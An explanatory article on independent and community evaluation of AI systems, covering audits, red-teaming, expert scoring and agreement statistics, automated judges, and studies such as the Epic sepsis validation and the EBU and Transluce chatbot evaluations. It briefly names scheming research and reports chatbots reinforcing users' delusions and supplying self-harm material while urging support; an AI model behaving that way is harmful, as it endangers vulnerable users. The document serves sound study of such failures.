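# Independent and Community Evaluation of AI Systems as a Check on Deployment

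## What is independent evaluation of AI, and how could it check deployment?

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing of AI systems by people who do not answer to the companies that build them. Evaluators include research organisations, government institutes, academics, doctors, journalists and groups of affected people. The companies also test their own systems, and usually decide for themselves whether the results are good enough for release. Outside testing attracts interest because a company that profits from a release has a reason to judge its product favourably, and because its staff may not think of the harms that people elsewhere will face.

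Deployment means putting a system into use. A developer, the organisation that builds a model or system, can deploy it by releasing it to the public or by having its own staff use it. A hospital, employer or city that adopts a system is also a deployer, even if it did not build the system. These systems range from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to software that sorts job applications.

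### What evaluators do, and what they test

People in the field use "evaluation" in both a broad and a narrow sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, uses it for a set of tasks presented to a model. The broad meaning suits questions about deployment better, because a score on a set of tasks is seldom enough to decide whether a hospital or an employer should use a product.

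An audit is an assessment against stated claims or criteria that ends in a documented conclusion. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, adds that an audit is part of a wider process in which the audited organisation has to answer for the result. Many so-called audits do not meet this standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that the audits' criteria varied widely.

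Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Bogen (2025) distinguishes two kinds in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights non-profit in Washington. Searching for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. Testing a particular safeguard works better with specialists who know exactly what behaviour they are trying to draw out.

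Some evaluators analyse evidence without running tests. Buck, who works at the research group Redwood and writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this work from producing facts. An organisation produces a fact when it measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and analyses evidence when it reads a developer's own risk report and judges whether the conclusions follow. Much of the evidence in such a report comes from the developer. The two kinds of work require different skills and can go wrong in different ways.

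An evaluation also needs to specify what it is testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program, often the product of learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use. For example, a software company might build a hiring tool on a language model that can read and summarise any text, adding instructions, a scoring scale and a screen for recruiters. A supermarket chain might then buy the tool, use it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and decide that no human will look at those in the bottom half.

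Evaluators can check different things at each stage. They can test whether the language model's summary of a CV changes when only the applicant's name changes, and whether the hiring tool's scores are related to how well people later do the job. They can also examine who loses the chance of an interview because of the supermarket's cut-off, which depends on the local pool of applicants and on what the employer wants. NAAIMES uses a hiring application to make a similar point: the right test depends on the business, because one may care most about not missing a strong candidate and another about filtering out weak ones.

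A good result at one stage therefore does not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the tools, memory and instructions around a model can affect its measured performance and even whether a capability shows up in the test. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, though checks in particular high-risk settings are still necessary.

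### Who tests, and how independently

A few specialist research organisations, mostly nonprofits, concentrate on frontier models. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests whether models have practical virology knowledge that could help someone misuse a pathogen. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

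The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. Academics have often worked on ordinary commercial products. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that their work exposed a bias, which companies then reduced. Professional bodies, such as medical colleges, can hold a product to the standards their members must meet. Journalists usually investigate systems already in public use, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Community groups contribute knowledge of errors that affect their members, or of languages that developers serve badly.

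People usually classify AI evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between evaluations done in-house (first-party), by contractors (second-party) and by outsiders (third-party). In practice, the labels are looser, and frontier developers commonly use "third party" for testers they have under contract and offer to pay. Bogen prefers to ask who chooses the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the evaluator hopes for more work from the same company, and uses the answers to rate independence as low, medium or high.

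| Independence | Who usually does the work | What it offers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The company's own staff, at times with outside partners | Early, privileged access, while changes are still easy | Staff may pick flattering tests or keep bad results quiet |
| Medium | Outsiders with a contract or formal agreement | Some access to documents, staff and unreleased products | Hopes of future work may soften the findings |
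| High | Journalists, academics, research institutions and advocacy groups; some reviewers under a court or regulator | A free choice of questions and free publication | Often limited to the public version, after release |

Two audits of hiring software show how much the audits in the middle row can differ. HireVue, which sells assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing company ORCAA. Readers had to accept a legal agreement to see the report, which did not state how far HireVue had influenced its wording. The academics who audited another hiring company, pymetrics, published their contract, protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid through a research grant to their university before it saw any results, and it could not edit or withhold the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to a conflict of interest.

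Testing of frontier models has the same gradations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2025) disclosed one effect of such terms after reviewing OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up a recommendation, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company regards drafts as confidential. Although this edit looks minor, a company could use the same right of approval to hold back an unwelcome result, and readers can tell the difference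 only if the evaluator is free to report what it had to remove.

Independence also requires more than freedom from the developer's influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators decide for themselves which methods to use and what the results mean, and that they report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue this work over time. The paper distinguishes taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it, using the example of a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes on AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led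 the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

### The case for outsiders

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom California's governor asked for advice, argues for third-party testing on the grounds of scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs or contracts to do so. Developers' staff tend to come from particular places and backgrounds, often very different from those of the people AI harms most, so a wider range of testers will find problems they miss. The public also needs assessments from people with no commercial tie to the developer. The report favours a policy of "trust but verify", which means taking seriously what developers know about their own technology and letting others confirm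 it.

Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and that safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. An auditor who visits several companies can also notice problems they share, which no single developer is in a position to see.

These arguments apply at different stages. The thousands of willing testers can reach a model only once it is public. Before release, only the few organisations that the developer admits can test it, and few experts combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Bogen observes that highly independent work usually becomes possible only after release, when harm may already have occurred. Evaluators who get access early enough to influence the release decision tend to work on the developer's terms.

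### From a test to a consequence

Suppose a workers' group suspects that the supermarket's screening turns away older applicants. It first has to choose a target, which means establishing that software ranks the applicants at all. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) places this step at the start of an audit because it is not always clear that there is an AI system to examine. Next the group needs access, which may be limited to the public application form or extend to the tool's inner workings. Then it tests the tool, perhaps by sending in pairs of applications that differ only in the year the applicant left school. Bogen advises evaluators to decide beforehand what result would count as a problem, because choosing a threshold afterwards makes it too easy to explain away a bad result. Finally, the group publishes its findings.

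Evaluators depend on others to act on their findings. The company that sells the tool may dispute the method or ignore the finding. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting evaluations in a standard form, would have developers publish their criteria and timelines for handling challenges, with corrections or further tests to follow once a finding is confirmed. After a correction, somebody should repeat the original test to check that it worked. If the company does nothing, a regulator, a court or the supermarket has to enforce a remedy.

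Papers differ on how strong that last step must be. In the scheme that *Can AI be Accountable?* discusses, the sanction is "audit advocacy", in which auditors inform an audience that may then bring about change. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* sets a stricter standard, under which the audited organisation faces consequences or otherwise has a responsibility to act. The stricter standard seems safer where the audience has little leverage. For example, a rejected applicant cannot take their business elsewhere, because the tool's customer is the supermarket.

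### Informing, pressing and barring

"Check" can mean three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about independent evaluation. An evaluation may inform a decision that someone else remains free to make, put pressure on that person by giving them more to lose from a bad decision, or block the release.

Developers mostly describe evaluation that informs their decisions. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In an August 2025 report, it gave outside assessment three functions: to confirm that the developer's own tests are sound, to try the model with different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Such work can "complement" internal safety processes but does not replace them, and developers may choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. The review of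 gpt-oss followed this pattern. OpenAI changed some of its methods on the assessors' advice, gave reasons for rejecting other suggestions, and kept the decision to release.

Information alone can still make a difference. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers dealt with before launch. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. This kind of check works best when the developer wants to know about problems and can fix them easily. It does not protect against a developer who knows about a danger and releases the system anyway.

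An evaluation can put pressure on a developer only if other people see the results. A published finding can lead customers to cancel, give a claimant evidence for a lawsuit or embarrass a company into fixing the problem. Ratings that rank developers against one another also create this pressure, but Buck thinks that the easier they make comparison, the more a developer risks by sharing private information with the rater. AI Lab Watch, for example, at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little about it, which made the rating less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Marking companies down for silence gives them a reason to disclose more, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss the rating.

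Somebody needs the authority to refuse a deployment in order to bar it. The supermarket can decline to buy the hiring tool for its own use, but no buyer in its position can stop the developer from offering the underlying language model to everyone else. Preventing that release requires a law or a binding agreement that makes release conditional on an evaluation result. Bogen lists this arrangement among the goals of assessment, as gating market access. The evaluator who supplies the result and the official who refuses permission may be different people.

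Law seldom gives outsiders even the first of those roles. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found self-assessment in ninety of them. Thirty allowed for an independent third party, and some of these offered self-assessment as an alternative. Even where the law calls for an outside audit, a poor one can lend credibility to a bad system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* calls this "audit washing" and points to New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. According to recent studies, an audit may satisfy that law and still assess bias incompletely.

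## What can outside domain experts find that developers do not?

A domain expert knows the field in which people use an AI system, such as medicine, law or journalism, but may know little about how the system works. Developers can measure speed, cost and many kinds of error without domain experts, but they have more trouble catching an answer that reads well and is wrong in a way only a practitioner would notice. An engineer may not notice that a chatbot has recommended the standard dose of a drug to someone whose kidneys cannot clear it. Some developers hire doctors who would notice this, so outsiders who find something new tend to have some advantage besides expertise. They may have records that the developer lacks, compare products that no single company would compare, or publish findings that a company would keep quiet.

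### How experts score an AI system

Pharmacists who want to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines first need realistic questions. If they write all the questions themselves, the questions will be too clear, because patients misspell drug names and forget to mention that they are pregnant. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) combines lightly edited questions from real people, questions that experts write to probe known weaknesses, and artificial questions that fill the gaps. A question set with many hard cases finds more faults, but it will also produce a higher share of bad answers than ordinary users receive.

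The next step is to write a scoring guide. If the pharmacists simply ask "Is this answer safe?", each of them will use their own standard. A guide splits the question into parts, such as whether the answer mentions a dangerous interaction and whether it tells the patient when to seek urgent help, and gives examples of answers that pass and fail. Goldfarb and colleagues base their guides on interviews. They show senior practitioners actual AI answers and ask which details mattered and what would have changed the verdict, because experts often find it hard to state their rules in the abstract.

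At least two experts then score the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Hiding the product's name also helps, since a pharmacist who has read bad reports about one chatbot may mark it more harshly. The scorers should preferably not be the people who wrote the guide, because the group needs to find out whether others understand it as its writers intended.

The pharmacists can now measure how far the scorers agree. The percentage of answers on which they gave the same verdict is misleading when most answers are fine, because two people who rarely object will agree most of the time by chance. For example, two experts might score the same 100 answers, each mark 20 as unsafe, and agree on 84.

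| | Second expert: unsafe | Second expert: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: unsafe | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First expert: safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If both had handed out their 20 "unsafe" marks at random, they would both have said "unsafe" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both "safe" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would thus produce agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, takes the improvement over chance and divides it by the largest improvement possible:

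κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these experts fell halfway between the two. If each expert had marked half the answers unsafe, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68, because less agreement would have been expected by chance.

If the pharmacists announce that a fifth of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, the figure will hide their disagreement. Each expert flagged a fifth of the answers, but they agreed on only 12, and at least one of them objected to 28. The developer could fairly reply that the rate might be 12% or 28%, and that a rival product with a rate of 17% may be no safer. But it could not fairly call the product safe, because both experts independently judged the same 12 answers unsafe. If one of those answers would have killed a patient, that matters more than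 the kappa. The pharmacists would do best to publish the 12, give the 16 disputed answers to a third expert, and find out whether the guide is vague or competent pharmacists differ on the point.

### Handing the scoring to a machine

Experts are slow and expensive, and developers change their models often, so many evaluators use an automated judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Evaluators need to check that the experts agree with each other before building a judge to imitate them. If the experts disagree, the judge has no definite standard to imitate but will still produce confident scores.

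Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, applied the whole sequence to AI answers about the news. They had conducted several hundred hours of expert interviews across all their fields of work. The resulting standards for news covered the quality of an answer's cited sources, its political neutrality and its factual accuracy, though the paper reports results only for the first two. Two experts who had not helped write the source standards labelled the citations independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team tuned the automated judge on one part of the labelled material and tested it on another. Two experts also labelled the answers for neutrality, with a senior colleague settling disagreements.

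The team measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The target was at least 0.67, and the two pharmacists above would have scored about 0.50. The team evaluated the judge with F1, which combines the proportion of the judge's labels that were right with the proportion of the labels it should have given that it actually gave. The target for F1 was 0.70.

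| What was scored | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against settled expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is approximately neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The automated judge met its target on all four, and the experts narrowly missed theirs on political lean. These scores don't show that the judge agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other, because F1 doesn't correct for chance and the judge was scored against a single label, set after the senior expert had resolved any disagreement.

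Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether the experts were needed. They gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a short description of the task with some examples but no expert labels, and had each devise a scoring scheme and revise it once. In spotting bad sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code, which is close to chance. The team concludes that a capable model cannot make up for missing expert reasoning.

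That conclusion needs some qualification, because the experts' own definitions set the target, and the guided judge had those definitions while the two agents had to guess them. The experiment does show that an unguided model will not arrive at the standards professionals use, which is a good reason to distrust the many evaluations in which one unguided model marks another. It does not show that the professionals' standards are right, and the paper concedes that an equally qualified panel might have produced different ones. Even the guided judge's scores for whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). A judge of this kind seems good enough to compare products over hundreds of answers, but not to settle a disagreement about a single answer.

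### What outsiders had that the developer lacked

Hospitals can sometimes check a prediction against what happened to the patient. Epic, an American electronic health records company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had published little about how well the model worked. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

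The researchers first measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's own documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert could have helped most when doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged 183 such patients, 7% of all the sepsis cases.

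Epic disputed the study, but in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported from company documents that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and it now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. It had also made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as a clue can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later confirmed that timing matters, because the accuracy of Epic's earlier model fell sharply when the study counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised the disease.

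The Michigan team tested the model using patient records and a defensible definition of sepsis, both of which it had permission to use. The work required no special insight into machine learning. Any of the hundreds of other hospitals that had bought the model could have run a similar test, but few published one.

Broadcasters have a comparable advantage when AI assistants answer questions about the news, because they know what their own reports said. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists at these broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

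The journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers. Gemini performed worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. The EBU attributes this mostly to poor sourcing.

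The exercise repeated an earlier BBC study, partly to see whether the assistants had improved. The EBU warns against comparing the results from all 22 broadcasters with that first study, since the BBC had worked alone. In the BBC's share of the answers, the proportion with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The tests took place in mid-2025, and all four companies have replaced their models since, so the percentages don't show how well the assistants of late 2026 perform. The comparison between countries is probably still more useful. The 22 newsrooms found similar sourcing faults in 14 languages at once, while a developer that tests mainly in English could easily mistake such a fault for a local problem. The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because AI assistants compete with them for readers, so a sceptic might want journalists outside these organisations to score a sample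 of the same answers.

Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models, published an evaluation of chatbots and mental health on August 31, 2026. It could put the same situation to many companies' models, though it had no patient records or archive of its own. It created 157 simulated users in crisis, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them deliberately difficult cases. Anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations made these users more lifelike. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers, all released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges, which human labellers helped to check, then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined and checked with more than 30 clinical experts.

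The newer models did much better than the older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users towards human help more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could reach the oldest models only through the developer API, so people who used them in a consumer app may have had different safeguards. Transluce also chose hard cases, so these rates don't show how often real conversations go wrong.

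The remaining failures are harder to see, and the clinicians seem to have helped find them. Many of the worrying answers came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. It might help write a farewell note, or write a story about suicide even though details in the conversation suggested that the user was the main character. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same answer, with a model urging the user to seek support but still supplying the harmful material. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass such an answer. Transluce also found that the consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the versions for software developers, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

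In their statements to Axios, none of the three largest developers disputed the results. OpenAI spoke of "encouraging progress", Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards hold and where they can improve, and Google said Gemini continues to get better. To let other researchers check its work, Transluce published the transcripts and scores, a template of its agreements with the companies, and a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation.

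About three weeks later, OpenAI released its own test. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open set of tests that more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop. The tests cover everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI had more than twice as many specialists as Transluce, but it also chose the questions for a test that will be used to evaluate its own products.

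### What companies report and what outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider view of what outsiders usually add than three studies can. It compares 186 reports that developers issued when they released a general-purpose model with 183 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 from developers, and 18 from developers who had tested other companies' models along with their own. The study scores the detail of each source's reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a result with enough explanation to interpret it) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content.

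Developers' reporting scored 0.72 on average, compared with 2.62 for third parties. Outsiders gave the fullest accounts of bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. Some developers had also begun to disclose less. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but made only vague remarks about it for Llama 4 in 2025. One employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that the company now played down bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies report nothing on the environment because they do not want to look bad.

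The gap between 0.72 and 2.62 probably overstates the difference in diligence between developers and outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, and they excluded research papers that were not peer-reviewed. A developer's report scores zero on every subject it omits, but an academic who never studied a model's energy use has no paper on it to score, so that omission isn't counted. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not whether it is correct. Still, a hospital or city that reads only the developer's report before adopting a model will learn very little about these subjects, however the outside studies were selected.

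Outsiders concentrate on popular models, mostly American and then Chinese, so a less widely used model may get no outside scrutiny. They also cannot learn some facts by testing. Even thousands of questions to a chatbot will not reveal where the training data came from, what the training cost, what computing equipment the developer used, or how many people in which countries labelled the data. Only the developer can report these things with authority. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental reporting and Anthropic averaged 0, which suggests that the obstacle is often the company's unwillingness to report. But a non-profit developer that rents its computers told the researchers that some suppliers would not give even the postcode of the data centre, which it needed to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

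The labour of moderators and labellers gets the least coverage. Only about 12% of developers' reports mentioned it, and outsiders hardly discussed it either. Adding domain experts would not fill that gap unless companies disclosed more.

### Judging answers or judging outcomes

Apart from the sepsis studies, all this work is limited because the experts judged what a system wrote and nobody observed what happened to a person who read it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this matters in mental health. The consequences of a conversation may unfold over months or years, long after the expert has scored it. The same reply may help one person and harm another for reasons the expert cannot see. The expert also has only text, without the posture, tone and long history available to a clinician with a patient in the room.

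The objection is sound, but it does not apply equally to every finding. A journalist can establish from an answer alone that it misreports the news, whatever the reader does next. A clinician who says that a chatbot should not encourage a delusion draws on long experience of what happens to patients. Transluce allowed for this difference by dividing its 14 behaviours into two groups. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, so a high rate of those is evidence of danger. The other seven, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are exploratory, and a high rate is a reason to investigate.

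Waiting for outcomes also means that some people are harmed before evaluators can detect a problem. Outcomes still leave some questions unanswered. Even the Michigan study measured only how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether patients in hospitals with the alerts lived longer. Researchers would have to compare wards with and without the alerts to learn that.

Goldfarb and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conclusion that expert intuition is reliable where a field has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. They also cite research that found experts do badly at long-range political forecasts, where feedback is scarce. By this test, a psychiatrist should be good at recognising a dangerous reply to a suicidal patient. The psychiatrist would have much less basis for predicting how two years of intimate conversation with a chatbot will affect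 people, because nobody has yet observed many people who have done this.

OpenAI put a question of that second kind to its own advisers, a council of eight researchers and other experts it had set up in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as giving advice, posing questions and helping to define healthy use. OpenAI chose the members, so they were not independent evaluators, but they had much the same expertise. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed them on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that they opposed it unanimously. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use the mode.

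The warning about dependence was a forecast that no one could have checked in January. OpenAI could test the warning about minors, and its own figures supported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the company's age-detection system at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults. OpenAI still kept developing the feature after the meeting, but planned to leave out pornographic images, audio and video.

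## How do users and affected communities test AI systems?

People who use an AI system every day, or whose lives it affects, often know of failures that developers and expert panels haven't thought to look for. Community evaluation lets them help decide what to test and what counts as harm. Some work alone with software that guides the search, some share records of their own conversations, and others meet in workshops or compete to make a model fail. These methods seldom require more from the developer than access to the product. They are much better at showing that a failure exists than at measuring how often it occurs, and the people who find a failure rarely have a say in what is done about it.

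### Why an average can miss a group

Suppose that a tenth of a chatbot's users write in a dialect it handles badly. It fails them 11% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. If all of them use it equally often, its overall failure rate is 2%:

(0.1 × 11%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 1.1% + 0.9% = 2%

An evaluator who checks 200 uses can expect very different results depending on where those uses come from.

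| Source of the 200 uses | Uses by dialect speakers | Expected failures among dialect speakers | Expected failures among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all uses | 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Dialect speakers only | 200 | 22 | 0 |

The random sample contains about four failures, split almost evenly between dialect speakers and other users, so nothing in it suggests that the dialect causes failures. More than a third of such samples would include at most one failure from a dialect speaker. Twenty-two failures are enough to show a pattern, and an evaluator who read them might also see which phrases cause the trouble. A random sample would need about 2,000 uses to include that many, and the evaluator would still have to know which users spoke the dialect.

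A developer could sample the dialect speakers itself if it knew that they were the group to look at. Users contribute mainly that knowledge.

### Guided audits by users

People who have never looked for bias in an AI system often struggle to begin and to explain what bothers them. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps with both. A user types two prompts for an image generator and sees the results side by side. Anyone who gets stuck can open examples from earlier expert audits, or look up which groups and harms other users have examined least. The report form has separate spaces for what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. Other users can then discuss the report.

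Forty-five students at an American university used the site to test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. After a ten-minute introduction, they worked alone for 40 minutes and then talked in groups. They could continue on a discussion forum for the next three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. An automated test might have caught the difference, but only if someone had thought to compare those two prompts.

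Ten people who evaluate generative AI at companies reviewed the reports. All of them thought reports like these would help them understand and reduce harms, but none of them worked on the product, so they didn't have to act on what they read.

Guidance also influences what people report. Participants who opened more of the examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted close variations on what they had read. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and no report combined, for example, age with sexual orientation.

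Deng and colleagues also had 84 online workers check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. In a few cases, however, everyone on the research team understood the complaint but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters came from groups with few members among the checkers. A company that filtered reports by majority vote could therefore discard the failures affecting minority groups that it had asked users to find.

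### Records of ordinary use

Participants in a guided audit deliberately look for problems, and some of what they find may rarely occur in normal use. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues instead collected conversations that people were having anyway (*MonitrLLM*, 2026). Their browser extension adds a short form to ChatGPT. The user describes the conversation, states its purpose and how it turned out, rates it from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link to the full transcript. The usual thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record whether someone liked an answer, but not what they needed it for.

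Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States tried the extension for two weeks and sent in 206 reports, 194 of them with usable transcripts. Two researchers read each transcript alongside the student's notes. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own note or rating showed that it had not met its goal.

Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, but 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) had failed. One student had 16 follow-up exchanges, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that the answers had been wrong about 10% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the transcript and the rating would have counted the conversation as a success.

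Students' conversations with ChatGPT failed 30% of the time when they included follow-up questions, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement may be counting some of its failures as successes. A user who gets a good answer at once has less reason to continue, so these figures don't show that length causes failure. The most common problem, in 15 of the 45 failures, was that ChatGPT misread the request or answered a different question. Only seven failures involved factual errors, but students could not report errors they didn't notice.

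Ojewale and colleagues asked students for conversations worth reflecting on, good or bad, and nobody knows how many others the students had, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students. Every method that relies on volunteered reports has this limitation. If the dialect speakers in the earlier example sent in 22 failures, the reports would prove that the chatbot fails them. But the 22 could have come from 200 uses, a rate of 11%, or from 20,000, a rate of 0.11%, which is far lower than everyone else's. One report can still justify action if the harm is severe. To estimate a rate, Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an option that automatically captures a random share of a participant's conversations.

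### Workshops built on a list of harms

Some harms leave no trace in a transcript, such as a privacy policy that few users can understand. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, report on a 90-minute workshop that looked for these as well. Sixteen queer people who were attending a machine-learning conference formed four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

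- a mental health chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide in it
- software that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the use of low-paid workers to label hateful material for training such software

The groups worked from a list of online risks to children that other researchers had drawn up. The list has four headings: content (what the system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it makes possible), contact (the connections it creates or breaks between people) and contract (the terms on which people use it or work on it). Each group spent 30 minutes looking for harms under these headings at five stages, from the decision to build the system to its evaluation. All four groups then compared their findings.

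The advertising group worried that someone who mentioned a gambling problem might see casino promotions, and that a queer user might see advertisements for conversion therapy. The group on image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit". If the definition treats drag performers as explicit, software that applies it perfectly will still remove their pictures. An accuracy test would not reveal the fault, because the test data would have been labelled using the same definition. In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The mental health group also thought the benefit of access to a chatbot might outweigh the harms for a young person who has no supportive therapist nearby, or who would be in danger if they sought one.

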